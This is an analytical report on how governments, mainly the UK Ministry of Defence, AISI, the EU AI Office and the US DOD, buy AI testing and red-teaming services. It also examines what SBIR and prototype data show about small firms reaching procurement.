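The Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which funds defense research by outside firms, began paying the firm Advai in 2020 to develop ways of fooling image-recognition and language software. In a later project with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, Advai designed printed patterns that make AI misidentify objects, so that a drone might mistake a van for a tree. By April 2025 Advai was finishing a second phase of that work, according to DASA's *Breaking AI to Make it Better*.

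Contract notices and government announcements give this sequence:

| Date | Work | Value | How the buyer chose Advai |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Defense research, one year | £296,415 | Open competition |
| January 2023 | Defense research, 11 months | £314,434 | Open competition |
| September 2023 | AI safety research, eight weeks | £122,870 | Direct award |
| November 2025 | Testing platform for the Defence AI Centre | Not published | Not published |
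| December 2025 | Data science for the Defence AI Centre | Part of £17.5 million | Competition |

The first three contracts total about £734,000, which would pay the imaginary firm's salaries for just under a year. On Contracts Finder, the government's website for contract notices, the notice for the first identifies it as a DASA contract but doesn't describe the work (Contracts Finder, 2022). The notice for the second gives no more detail (Contracts Finder, 2023). Both notices list April 27, 2022 as the closing date. If the two contracts came from the same call, Advai waited more than four months for one and almost nine for the other.

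The direct award was for research into "a unique capability Advai have", according to Contracts Finder (2023). The official handling it used an energy department email address, but that department shares a purchasing team with the department responsible for AISI, and the notice doesn't identify who wanted the research. It also lists Advai as not a small business, though both earlier notices list it as one. Counts of small firms' sales based on these notices are therefore likely to contain errors.

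The AI Model Arena is the strongest evidence that the Ministry of Defence uses Advai's technology. In November 2025 the Defence AI Centre, which promotes the use of AI across the armed forces, announced that it had developed the platform with Advai and a government investment fund for national security technology. The platform builds on earlier work in which Advai helped the Royal Navy compare models from several suppliers side by side. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* says the platform can assess up to 100 models at once.

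*The AI Model Arena* (Fawcett, 2025), published by Advai, describes the Arena, a system that puts suppliers' trained models through the same tests. Suppliers submit the models through a common software interface, and Advai says it designs the tests with the office that needs the AI. The tests measure how a model behaves in normal conditions, in unusual ones, and when an adversary tries to deceive it. Officials see the results on a leaderboard. Advai says the Arena can evaluate up to 20 times as many models as a traditional pilot in half the time and for less money, but it doesn't give the data behind this claim.

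The Arena went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. Six months later the Ministry of Defence opened a competition on it for software that lets drones in a swarm recognize military objects. Suppliers had until October 11 to submit models for the first stage. The best could then work with military users on more realistic data, and a further stage was planned for early 2027. The Ministry said in its *UK4 Notice* that it would judge suppliers on how their models performed, "rather than on written proposals alone". The US Army's contests for testing tools don't seem to have run rival products on the same task.

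So the Arena has moved beyond a demonstration, though it may not yet be a permanent purchase. The Washington think tank CSIS still calls it a "working pilot" in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) and recommends giving it protected funding. The notice for the drone competition doesn't mention Advai, and no contract for the platform appears to be public, so it is unclear how much the firm earns from it or for how long.

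Advai may have succeeded partly because its customer uses the tool in the customer's own work, as the US Army's prize office does with its scoring software. Officials choosing between dozens of AI suppliers save time if the tool does the first comparison, and the faults it finds belong to the suppliers.

### Advai wins data science, Deloitte wins assurance

In December 2025 Advai also won a contract to supply data scientists to the Defence AI Centre. The contract was one of five lots worth £17.5 million in total. Deloitte won the lot for AI assurance, the British term for testing and other checks that show whether an AI system is fit to use. Capgemini, Applied Data Science Partners and Rowden Technologies won the other three, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025).

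The competition drew 49 bids and took 77 days from launch to contract. Each supplier could bid for at most two lots, a rule meant to stop a few companies from winning all the lots. It isn't known whether Advai bid for the assurance lot. That lot was mainly for people to lead the centre's assurance program and advise its staff, work that suits a large consultancy better than a firm with a testing tool.

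Under its lot, Advai is to develop ways of measuring and checking prototypes, and to examine AI from other suppliers. The firm, which is known for breaking AI, is also to build AI tools for users, up to an early working version, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Pipeline Notice DDAI 006 DAIC AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025). If one of those tools later competed against other suppliers' products in the Arena, the ministry would need somebody other than Advai to design the tests.

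The planned contracts were to run for two years, with an optional third. The ministry would order work in batches, up to a limit, but hasn't published the limit for each lot. An equal split would give Advai £3.5 million, almost five times the value of its three earlier contracts, but the ministry could order much less.

CSIS recommends a separate route for buying AI assurance, so the ministry could hire approved testers independently of the company that built the system. It also wants every AI contract to include money for monitoring after delivery. The ministry's AI rules already require such monitoring, but CSIS warns that unfunded monitoring depends on goodwill.

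### What the AI Security Institute has bought

AISI opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and studies the most advanced models, especially whether they could help with cyberattacks or weapons. The contracts below probably do not cover all of its outside research.

| Supplier | Work | Start | Maximum value | Recorded as small? |
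|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluation and advice | February 2024 | £293,151 | No |
| Smarter Society | Running a fund for outside evaluations | October 2024 | £2.3 million | Yes |
| Faculty | Mapping ways to attack AI systems | November 2024 | £298,630 | No |
| Capgemini | Strategic business partner | December 2024 | £1.875 million | No |
| Frontier Economics | Research projects on request | January 2025 | £3 million | No |
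| Rethink Priorities UK | Cyber and autonomy evaluations | July 2025 | £5 million | Yes |
| SaferAI | Review of AISI's risk methods | October 2025 | £63,543 | Yes |

These contracts total about £12.8 million, of which suppliers recorded as small could receive 57 percent. Not all of the money is for testing AI. Capgemini's contract was for general support (Contracts Finder, 2025), and Frontier Economics' was for a series of projects that AISI would define as its needs emerged (Contracts Finder, 2025). Faculty's work was closer to red-teaming. It had to identify where certain commercial AI systems were open to attack and which safeguards protected them (Contracts Finder, 2024).

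AISI used direct awards when it wanted a specialist quickly. It gave Pattern Labs, an American start-up, a contract for £195,434 in January 2024 and had raised the value by exactly half by early April, according to Contracts Finder (2024). The rules then capped several kinds of change to an existing contract at 50 percent. SaferAI, a small Paris organization, got a direct award because DSIT judged that competition was impossible for technical reasons (DSIT, 2025). That judgment is more plausible for a review by particular experts than for a standard software tool, and a long competition would have made little sense anyway given the contract's price.

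The largest contract shows a better way to include small firms. AISI invited bids through a government-wide list of AI suppliers that any qualified firm could join for free at any time, usually within ten working days. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized organizations. NIST received two bids for comparable cyber work, from a list it had closed almost two years earlier. AISI gave 70 percent of the marks to quality, 20 percent to price, and 10 percent to social value, meaning wider benefits to the public. This weighting helps specialists that can't undercut a big consultancy.

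The winner, Rethink Priorities UK, is part of a research nonprofit. DSIT first estimated the work at £2.5 million and set the maximum at £5 million. Like NIST, AISI was buying research and people's time more than finished software. AISI already gives away Inspect, its own program for running evaluations, so a small firm would do better to offer it difficult new tests than a similar program.

Small firms may also have been able to get work through the evaluation fund. AISI wanted to "massively increase" the number of tests it could run for dangerous abilities, and to study how models refuse harmful requests and how users get around the refusals. It hired Smarter Society to administer payments for outside work. A firm with one good test might find it much easier to apply to such a fund than to bid for a £5 million contract. The notice, which Contracts Finder (2025) published almost a year after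 the award, doesn't name the evaluators who received money, so it is hard to tell how many were small firms.

In January 2025 AISI also proposed its own supplier list, worth up to £19.5 million over three years. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) invited firms that do red-teaming, cyber testing, studies of human behavior and several other kinds of research to an online meeting. DSIT expected to start the formal competition that May, but no tender seems to have followed. Small firms may not have lost much, because a specialized list could have closed to newcomers for years, as the Pentagon's did, while the general one stayed open.

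The British government made its largest known direct award for AI testing to a public institution. In January 2026, it signed a four-year, £10.5 million contract for the Centre for AI Measurement, which CSIS says is based at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The centre must produce at least three research outputs a year, according to Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement*. Better measurement methods could help small testing firms prove that their tools work, but the contract doesn't require anyone to buy those tools.

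### Pre-commercial procurement in the European Union

European Union buyers can pay several firms to develop competing solutions to the same problem, an approach called pre-commercial procurement. The firms usually begin with designs, and the buyer pays those with the best designs to build prototypes. It then chooses the best prototypes for a limited test in real conditions. The firms normally keep the intellectual property, while the buyer gets the right to use the results and pays less than it would for exclusive ownership.

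Staged competition would suit AI testing well. A hospital group could ask four firms to each build a tool that detects when a model reading X-rays becomes less accurate, then test the last two tools on the same year of scans to see which missed more of the model's mistakes and which raised more false alarms. The US SBIR program, by contrast, doesn't require agencies to compare finished prototypes.

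EU procurement law exempts research services from the usual competition rules if the buyer shares the risks and benefits with the suppliers, but the exemption doesn't cover buying the finished product in quantity. For that, the hospitals would normally have to hold a new tender, and a company that took no part in the research could win it. A small firm would have to wait and bid again after years of development.

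EU law offers an alternative, the innovation partnership, which covers both development and purchase. The buyer holds one competition at the start and can then buy the result without another if it meets the agreed performance and cost. This is closer to the US prototype agreements that lead to production. However, the buyer has to describe its need and set the terms before the product exists, which is hard for a tool meant to counter attacks that nobody has invented yet.

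### The European AI Office's tender

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the most capable AI models under the EU's AI Act. In 2025 it invited bids for technical help with AI safety, worth about €9 million in total. It was buying services for its own use, so it didn't need a separate purchase after a research stage.

The office divided the work into six lots. Five covered specific dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and wider risks to society. Each of these lots involved studying how the harm might happen and developing tests for it. The sixth lot was for software to run evaluations of AI agents, which is closer to what the imaginary firm sells.

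Dividing the work by type of danger lets a specialist bid for the part it understands, much as NIST separated biology from hacking. But the lots average about €1.5 million, and an expert in cyberattacks may never have run a multiyear contract for the Commission. EU rules allow firms to bid as a consortium and to rely on one another's staff and finances, so a five-person firm could supply the tests while a larger partner handles the administration.

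## How often small firms' defense work leads to procurement

Most small firms that win DOD research money later receive more federal money, usually for more research. At most about 15 percent go on to win a sizable DOD procurement contract, and the true share may be closer to 5 percent. These figures cover US defense technology in general and don't separate out AI evaluation tools. A few well-documented purchases, such as the Navy's mine-detection software, aren't enough to estimate how often a small firm's trial leads to a sale.

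### Different outcomes under one name

After the imaginary five-person firm finishes an SBIR prototype of its red-teaming tool, the command might fund follow-on research to adapt the tool to a second AI assistant, and a contracting officer might label that contract Phase III. The command might also sign a production contract for the finished tool. The command's staff might run the tool every month or never install it. Officials and companies call almost any of these outcomes "transition", though none guarantees the others.

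GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) describes two projects that show how a prototype's use or "transition" can be confused with procurement. In one, called Harmonious Rook, companies used commercial data and machine learning to detect interference with satellite navigation. Officials told GAO that three of the four prototypes were already supporting operations in several organizations, but GAO lists no production contract for them. In the other, a new aircraft design "transitioned" to an Air Force contract for further prototyping.

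A production contract doesn't guarantee wide use. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) describes the Army's 2021 deal with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets, originally worth up to $21.9 billion. After technical problems and delays, the Army cut back the program. By April 2025 it had committed about $1.4 billion and was planning a new competition for a different version.

A success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. AFWERX reports that 84 percent of the companies with its large matched awards have reached Phase III. Gaster (2025), in *Strategic Options for the DOD SBIR Program*, puts the share with Phase III revenue at about 56 percent. The two counts may cover different dates, and AFWERX's may include commercial sales.

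### Why DOD cannot count what it buys

More than a decade ago, Congress asked GAO how much SBIR technology reached military users. GAO could not determine this, according to its report *Small Business Innovation Research*, because DOD's records had large gaps and its SBIR programs had no common definition of transition. Projects could also end years before anyone used the results, which made the technology harder to track.

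In 2016, DOD opened a reporting system in which large prime contractors could record their Phase III contracts with small firms. In May 2018, it defined transition for its SBIR managers as any process that results in a DOD program, system, product or service using the technology. For reporting purposes, the definition also covers direct sales to the government or its suppliers, and any Phase III award. Since a Phase III award can pay for research alone, a technology can count as transitioned before anyone uses it.

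Phase III records were still poor in September 2025, when GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025) called the data "limited and not reliable enough" to compare the results of different kinds of SBIR award. The federal contract database has only an optional field for marking a contract as Phase III, and firms have few duties to report their sales once an award ends. In July 2026, Cohen (2026) still listed documenting the move to Phase III among the main challenges for DOD's program.

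The National Academies committee that reviewed the program found that definitions and coding vary between the military services, and that the label sometimes appears only in a contract's written description. Subcontracts are even harder to trace. If a large company buys an SBIR firm and builds the firm's technology into a bigger system, later sales usually appear under the buyer's name. Gaster counted 2,120 SBIR firms that had been acquired by 2024.

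These gaps mostly make the program look less successful than it is, but the Phase III label can also overstate its success. In the Digital Force case, recording the surveillance system's full price as Phase III spending would credit SBIR with far more than the camera.

### What happened to 5,919 firms

Because of the missing labels, the National Academies committee tracked firms instead of technologies. It used public records to identify 5,919 firms that had received at least one DOD SBIR or STTR award between 2012 and 2020, then looked for other federal awards to those firms worth at least $1.5 million. This threshold was higher than a Phase II award at the time and matched the median Phase III contract in public data.

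By this measure, 63 percent of the firms, or about 3,730, received other federal funding. The committee cites an earlier survey of 1,681 SBIR firms that found a similar share, 65 percent. More than half of the firms with other federal funding got it from DOD. Of the DOD-funded firms, 92 percent had won their SBIR award before the larger award, and 85 percent received research contracts.

The committee then states that "very few (15 percent)" of DOD's SBIR and STTR firms received procurement contracts. It is unclear which firms it divided by:

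- **All 5,919 firms.** This is the literal meaning of the sentence. Fifteen percent of 5,919 is about 890 firms.
- **Only firms with later DOD funding.** The committee doesn't give their number. Sixty-three percent of 5,919 is 3,729, and half of that is about 1,865. Fifteen percent of 1,865 is about 280 firms, or 5 percent of the original group. If all 3,729 had received DOD money, the answer would be about 560 firms, or 9 percent.

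The second reading is more likely because the 85 percent figure in the same paragraph explicitly refers to firms with later DOD funding, and the two figures add up to exactly 100. Under the first reading, that total would be a coincidence. The wording still allows the first reading, so "at most 15 percent" is the safest way to quote the result.

Tracking firms' later contracts can overstate or understate the program's effect. If a company developed a sonar filter under SBIR, failed to sell it, and later won a $3 million contract to maintain radios, it would count as a success. If a large contractor paid a firm to put its filter on every Navy submarine, the sale might not appear in public records. The committee also had no access to classified contracts. It believes its figures probably understate the program's effect, which is plausible for weapons components. However, it couldn't measure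 how much of the later work used SBIR technology.

The committee doesn't treat the low procurement share as a failure. Military equipment takes years to test, and a small firm rarely builds a complete system. Some of the research contracts may therefore have led to purchases after 2020 or through a larger company, or the work may have ended with those contracts. The committee evidently thought the question was open, because it recommended a rigorous study of how to move SBIR technology into procurement sooner.

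### Four dollars for every dollar

Between 2012 and 2020, DOD spent $13.5 billion on SBIR and STTR awards. The firms that won these awards also received $59.2 billion in other DOD contracts, or about $4.40 for each award dollar.

As the committee warns, this ratio isn't a return on investment, because the $59.2 billion is money DOD spent. If DOD had paid twice as much for the same products, the ratio would have looked better. A real return would compare the cost of the research with its benefits, such as money saved or accidents prevented. For a red-teaming tool, the benefit might be the damage avoided by fixing an AI assistant before an enemy attacked it.

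The ratio shows that other parts of DOD wanted to hire these firms, but not that SBIR was the reason. *Overview of the SBIR Program* (Feldman, 2025), a set of slides made while the National Academies study was under review, says that each SBIR dollar "generates" four dollars of later research funding. The published study supports only the weaker claim that the same firms received both SBIR money and later research funding.

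An average of four to one is also a poor guide to what a typical firm earns. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Defense-Sponsored Innovation Programs* (Bresler and Bresler, 2023) covers 4,703 firms that won DOD awards from fiscal year 2012 to 2021. Those firms received $13.1 billion from SBIR and STTR and $60 billion from Phase III and other DOD contracts, a ratio similar to the committee's. Only 29 percent of them earned more from those contracts than they had received in SBIR money, so a minority of firms with large contracts produced the high average.

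### The comparison with 34,000 other firms

The National Academies committee compared SBIR firms with more than 34,000 firms that had done research for the federal government without a DOD SBIR or STTR award. SBIR firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to win other DOD contracts, and 28 points more likely to win research contracts. The link between SBIR awards and other contracts was strongest in the Army and Navy, and in every service it was stronger for research than for procurement.

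The committee assumed that the other firms would want to work for DOD because it is the largest federal buyer of research. But a firm that studies crop diseases for the Department of Agriculture may never have wanted a military customer, whereas every firm in the SBIR group had applied to DOD at least once. The SBIR firms were also younger, and more likely to hold patents and raise private money.

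The committee's statistical model adjusts for differences between firms and between years. This helps account for traits that stay the same, such as a firm's location, but can't fully account for a change in strategy. A firm that hires a retired admiral in 2016 and starts pursuing Navy work may win both an SBIR award and a larger contract, even if the award did nothing to bring about the contract. The committee therefore describes its result as a correlation. A better test would compare winners with applicants that narrowly missed an award, as researchers have done for some Air Force awards.

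Firms less than five years old received follow-on research funding at about the same rate as older firms, which is encouraging for young AI companies. But they were no better than older firms at reaching procurement.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's 51 percent

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which ran Project AMMO with the Navy, reports that 51 percent of its projects with at least one completed prototype moved to production, according to the body of GAO's report on DIU. The report's summary describes this less precisely as 51 percent of completed prototypes. DIU signed 450 prototype agreements from fiscal year 2016 through 2023, and 62 of them had led to production awards.

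Sixty-two out of 450 is about 14 percent, but that isn't DIU's success rate either. DIU expects a prototype to take one to two years, so many of the later prototypes were unfinished. Production can also start long after a prototype is finished. Two companies completed prototypes of small underwater drones for the Navy in 2019, and one of them got a production contract in 2023. GAO described the other prototype as still available.

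The drone project counts as a success even though only one of its two suppliers had sold anything, so 51 percent isn't a firm's own chance of a sale. That chance depends on how many companies DIU hires for each project and how many of them the buyer keeps.

Comparing the 51 percent with the National Academies' 15 percent would be a mistake for several reasons:

- DIU counts projects that have finished a prototype. The National Academies count firms, including those that never got beyond a feasibility study.
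- DIU usually adapts commercial products that already work. SBIR often pays to find out whether an idea is possible.
- The offices that want the technology provided more than 90 percent of the money for DIU's prototypes. An SBIR firm can complete its research without any such office.
- DIU counts production awards without a minimum size, while the committee looked for awards of at least $1.5 million.

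A fairer comparison would start with SBIR firms that had finished a prototype paid for largely by a future user, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

About half of the Defense Innovation Unit's (DIU) completed projects had not reached production. DIU officials called this a reasonable level of risk for experiments. They also told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that a prototype can work and still not reach production because the program office can't secure long-term funding. In five of the six projects GAO examined, DIU had identified a possible route to production before signing the agreements. One was a cybersecurity project for which US Cyber Command was prepared to pay for both the trial and the work that followed. Three of the project's four prototypes led to production awards.

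### $16 billion in prototypes with unknown results

DIU accounts for a small part of DOD's prototype agreements. The department as a whole committed more than $16 billion to such agreements in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO, and does not know how many led to production.

The federal database records when DOD moves from a prototype to a production agreement of the same flexible kind, and DOD committed $2 billion to such production agreements in 2024. But DOD can also buy the finished product through a standard contract, which the database doesn't link to the prototype. Dividing the $2 billion by the $16 billion spent on prototypes would therefore give a meaningless success rate, because it would leave out the standard contracts and compare production of older prototypes with spending on new ones.

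DOD asks its contracting staff to report the missing contracts by hand. For fiscal year 2023, they listed 48 standard production contracts that had followed prototypes, but GAO found that only seven were. Most of the others were prototype or production agreements that staff had miscategorized. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the form, and DOD has since restored it.

GAO also examined how 18 weapons projects planned to move from prototype to delivery. Ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts without using their right to skip a new competition, often with more development first. Two planned to use that right, two would deliver equipment through prototype agreements alone, and four had not decided. Officials who chose standard contracts wanted more information about the supplier's costs. These were missile, artillery and space projects, so the proportions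 are weak evidence of how governments would buy a software subscription.

Better records would be especially useful now for companies that sell software. In March 2025 the defense secretary told DOD to make flexible agreements the default for projects on its software acquisition pathway. Without knowing how earlier agreements turned out, DOD can't tell whether this will bring more software into use or just pay for more trials.

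### Are repeat winners "SBIR mills"?

Critics use the term "SBIR mills" for companies that depend on research awards and rarely sell DOD a product. The senators who wanted to cap a firm's awards in 2026 had these companies in mind.

Bresler and Bresler provide much of the evidence against them. They work for PW Communications, a consultancy that has received SBIR money for work on getting funded technology into use. In their data, 16 percent of firms had a contract labeled Phase III. Counting any other DOD contract raises the share to 58 percent, and adding DOD subcontracts raises it to 63 percent. The National Academies committee also reported 63 percent, but the match is a coincidence because the committee counted awards from every federal agency and excluded small ones.

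The 25 largest recipients of SBIR money received 18 percent of the total. Twenty of them had been winning awards for more than 20 years. One, Charles River Analytics, had worked on ship maintenance, career planning for soldiers, robotic caregivers and fabrics with built-in sensors. Bresler and Bresler doubt that a small company can be at the forefront of so many fields. They argue that such firms are mainly good at writing proposals, and that SBIR managers have little reason to object because DOD judges them on whether they spend their budgets and follow the rules.

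The study's data are more favorable to the 25 biggest recipients than its conclusion that they are "among the least likely" to get technology into use. All 25 had some Phase III income, compared with 16 percent of firms overall. According to the table, five of the 25 (20 percent) earned more from Phase III than they had received from SBIR, compared with 6 percent of all firms, although the text puts the number at four.

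Adding up the figures in their tables gives this comparison:

| Later DOD income counted | All 4,703 firms, per SBIR dollar | Top 25 firms, per SBIR dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled Phase III contracts | $0.78 | $0.75 |
| Phase III and other DOD contracts | $4.57 | $1.80 |
| All of these plus DOD subcontracts | $9.05 | $2.65 |

Bresler and Bresler consider contracts labeled Phase III the most reliable measure. By that measure, the top 25 companies did about as well as everyone else, but one of them, Progeny Systems, earned half of the group's Phase III money. The other 24 earned 39 cents in Phase III contracts for each SBIR dollar.

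Gaster, whose paper appears on the website of an association of SBIR firms, replies that DOD should judge the program as a portfolio, in which a few big successes make up for many failures. Progeny's torpedo and submarine equipment would be such successes. He adds that contracting officers often leave off the Phase III label, and that a ten-year window is too short because projects reach the market an average of seven years after Phase II starts. He cites a survey of DOD's Phase II awards from 1995 to 2012 in which 58 percent of projects had produced sales, though only about a quarter of the sales by value were military.

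The objections about labels and time are fair. The portfolio argument is weaker for repeat winners, because an investor has to guess which new company will succeed, while DOD can look at two decades of results before giving a repeat winner its next award. Gaster's preferred measure, which includes all DOD contracts and subcontracts, also makes the top 25 look worse. He presents their return of 2.6 to 1 as highly positive, but the average for all firms in the same data is about 9 to 1. That average may include large contracts that had nothing to do with SBIR, so the comparison isn't conclusive either.

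GAO's work suggests that any problem with firms that win many awards involves few companies. *Small Business Research Programs* (2024) identified 22 firms that received 50 or more Phase II awards across all agencies between 2011 and 2020. According to Gaster's account of that report, these firms brought in 89 cents of sales and investment per SBIR dollar, compared with $1.15 for other firms. Counting only money from DOD, they brought in slightly more than the others, 45 cents compared with 40. Congress raised the performance standards for such firms in 2022, but GAO found that most already met them and that few would face meaningful consequences for falling short.

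### The jump after five awards

The National Academies committee took a much more favorable view of repeat winners. Firms with only one or two Phase I awards were slightly more likely to win other DOD contracts than firms outside the program. After five Phase I awards, the difference rose to roughly 20 percentage points. The committee suggests that firms learn how defense contracting works and get to know the officials who can help them. In its chapter on experienced firms, the committee also found that those with more than 50 awards were more likely to turn a feasibility study into a prototype contract.

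This only partly answers the critics, because the jump at five awards came mostly from research contracts, and they object to companies that depend on those. The committee has better evidence from the few firms with more than 50 Phase I awards, which won non-research DOD contracts more often than comparable firms outside the program.

The claim in Feldman's slides that "only firms with > 50 awards realized DOD procurement activity" can't be literally true. Only 25 firms received more than 50 Phase II awards from DOD between 2012 and 2023, but even the lowest estimate from the committee's figures is about 280 firms with procurement contracts. The slide probably means that only the most frequent winners did clearly better at procurement than the comparison group.

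Selection could also explain much of the jump. Over those 12 years, 55 percent of the firms with a Phase I award from DOD won just one. Some firms that stopped early must have had poor ideas, lost interest in defense or found better customers elsewhere. The firms that reached five awards kept applying and impressing reviewers, and they might have won larger contracts anyway. Larger contracts could even lead to more awards, if a firm uses the income from a big Navy contract to hire people who write more SBIR proposals.

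The imaginary firm might therefore do better to look for one office that wants its tool than to try to collect five awards in the hope of a breakthrough. In fiscal year 2023, DOD funded 24 percent of proposals on topics it had defined and 16 percent on open topics, where firms suggest their own ideas. At those rates, winning five awards would take about 21 to 31 proposals.

The committee used its findings to argue against strict limits on repeat winners. The Army Research Office paid for the study. The correlations give reason to think a limit could exclude useful suppliers, but they don't show what would happen if the same money went to newer firms.

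### Would AI evaluation tools do better?

The National Academies committee broke down its results by military service, firm type and number of awards, but not by product, so its study doesn't give a success rate for AI evaluation tools. GAO doesn't report a separate rate for DIU's AI portfolio. Even that rate might not apply to evaluation tools, because a company that uses AI to track ships faces different buyers from one that tests AI.

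AI testing tools may be adopted faster because they don't need a factory, and an office can try one on a single system before buying it for others. The three production awards at Cyber Command show that security software can reach production quickly when a buyer is ready. Space Force officials told GAO that a small, software-heavy project was better suited to going straight from prototype to production than a hardware-based one. Even so, they signed its prototype agreements in September 2023 and planned the production award for 2028, by which time a set of attacks on language models could be long out of date.

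Lasting adoption may be harder because of the missing budget lines, free alternatives and reluctant sponsors described earlier. Existing data can't show whether these problems outweigh the advantage of cheap software.

AI evaluation tools are also more likely than most defense products to be missing from the figures. In the Navy's 2025 purchase, the monitoring firms were suppliers to Domino, so a search for direct contracts would have missed their sales. Low prices can also keep sales out of the figures. If eight commands each signed a separate $200,000 subscription, the imaginary firm would take in $1.6 million a year, comfortably more than its payroll, but none of those contracts would reach the National Academies' $1.5 million threshold.

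## The Air Force test of letting firms propose their own ideas

Air Force contest data are better evidence than contract counts of whether an SBIR award helps a firm. In 2018 the Air Force began running two kinds of SBIR contest at the same time, one for firms' own ideas and one for ideas it had specified. It kept the losing firms' scores, so researchers could compare firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. Winning with its own idea raised a firm's chance of a later defense contract, while winning with a specified idea mainly led to more SBIR awards. The data cover every kind of technology and don't separate out AI evaluation tools.

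### Two contests with the same scoring

In a conventional SBIR contest, the Air Force describes what it wants, often in great detail. One topic was a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 the Air Force added "open" contests, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. The imaginary five-person firm could have entered its red-teaming tool in an open contest, even though no planner had written a requirement for it.

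Howell, Rathje and colleagues compared open and conventional contests in *Opening Up Military Innovation* (2025). An open Phase I award was worth about $50,000 and lasted three months, during which the winner had to show that its idea was feasible and look for an Air Force customer. A conventional award was worth $150,000 and lasted nine months. Open contests drew an average of 275 proposals, of which the Air Force funded almost half, while conventional contests drew about 14, of which it funded roughly one in six.

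The scoring was the same in both. Evaluators independently rated each proposal's technology, team and commercial potential. The Air Force added up the ratings and funded the proposals with the highest totals until the money ran out.

Open contests spread quickly. The Air Force aimed to spend 80 percent of its SBIR budget on them, and in 2022 Congress told every part of DOD with an SBIR program to hold at least one a year.

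### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

Suppose an open contest has money for 100 awards. The proposals in 100th and 101st place are probably about equally good, but only one of the two firms gets an award. One such pair proves little. If narrow winners across many contests go on to do better than narrow losers, though, the award is the likely reason. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. In simplified form, Howell and colleagues estimated this equation:

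later result = b₁ × award + b₂ × award × open + rank and score + contest + chance

"Award" is 1 for a winner and 0 for a loser, and "open" is 1 in an open contest and 0 in a conventional one, so the effect of a conventional award is b₁ and the effect of an open award is b₁ + b₂. The rank and score terms allow for the tendency of better proposals to come from firms that do better anyway, leaving only the jump in outcomes at the winning line. The contest term limits comparisons to firms in the same contest. Firms close to the line get more weight.

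The method would fail if evaluators could push their favorites above the winning cutoff. Howell and colleagues found no sign of this. Firms' scores didn't bunch just above the cutoff, and before the contest, narrow winners had no more contracts, investors or patents than narrow losers.

The main sample consists of 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Of these, 1,056 entered open contests and 1,227 entered conventional ones. The researchers followed them until January 2023, at least three years after the last award.

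### Open awards led to contracts, conventional awards to more awards

The table gives the effects in percentage points. The averages cover winners and losers in both kinds of contest. The last column gives the 95 percent range for the difference between the two effects, calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Later result | Average | Effect of conventional award | Effect of open award | Range for the gap |
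|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOD contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 | 1 to 39 |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 | 1 to 24 |
| Any patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 | 4 to 31 |
| Highly original patent | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 | 3 to 14 |
| At least two more SBIR awards | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 | −20 to 0 |

Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of a DOD contract outside SBIR by 11.4 percentage points, with a range of roughly 2 to 21. That is a large effect for $50,000, even at the low end. The effect on venture capital is also large, though probably not the 178 percent of the average that Howell and colleagues report, because their table implies about 128 percent.

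The estimates are imprecise partly because the main sample includes only six open contests. Much of the gap in defense contracts between open and conventional awards comes from the negative estimate for conventional awards, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence that open awards help is therefore stronger than any evidence that conventional awards do harm.

Conventional awards did seem to lead to more SBIR awards. The estimated effect is 9.3 percentage points, three times the average, but the range of uncertainty extends slightly below zero. A larger sample of 21,365 proposals, which goes back to 2003 and includes earlier winners, gives a smaller but more certain estimate of 3.2 points. That increase is modest, since 46 percent of applicants in the larger sample won repeat awards.

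Howell and colleagues call this "lock-in", meaning that firms get used to living on research awards. Conventional awards made between 2003 and 2016 had no positive effect on defense contracts, venture capital or patents, although the researchers could follow every firm for at least six years. Open contests didn't exist for most of that time, so they can't have been drawing away the best ideas. A second award can also be a sensible next step on a hard problem, but if that were the usual reason for repeat awards, some of the extra research should eventually have led to other contracts.

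The researchers also found no effect from winning the much larger Phase II award. They suggest that the prospect of Phase II may be part of why an open Phase I award appeals to investors.

### Did openness matter, or only the firms it attracted?

Open contests attracted different firms. Almost 10 percent of their applicants had already raised venture capital, compared with 2 percent in conventional contests, and fewer had held defense contracts. If an award does more for a start-up than for an established contractor, the Air Force might have done just as well by inviting start-ups to conventional contests.

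When Howell and colleagues adjusted for each firm's age, size and field of technology, the gap in defense contracts fell only slightly, from 20 points to 18.6. They also split the sample by age and size and found that young and small firms didn't account for the result.

The results by firm size are less encouraging for the imaginary firm. Among firms with about five employees or fewer, open awards were no better than conventional ones at helping them win defense contracts, although the estimate is very uncertain. Among larger firms, open awards had a 38-point advantage, but most of it came from a 31-point drop in contracts after a conventional award. Winning $150,000 seems unlikely to do a firm that much damage, so the drop may be a fluke of a small sample.

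Another test used only conventional contests. The researchers measured how broad each topic was by how much the wording of its proposals' abstracts varied. Awards increased patenting by about 7 points more on the broadest third of topics than on narrow ones. The advantage in defense contracts was about 6 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for firm size, age and technology. This is decent evidence that broad topics encourage invention, but weak evidence that they lead to military sales.

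The most convincing test covers 507 firms that had entered a conventional contest before 2018 and later entered an open one. Winning an open award raised these firms' chance of a defense contract by 16 percentage points, from a high average of 47 percent. Conventional awards had almost no effect on the same group. These firms were clearly willing to enter conventional contests, so the result can't be due to open contests attracting newcomers.

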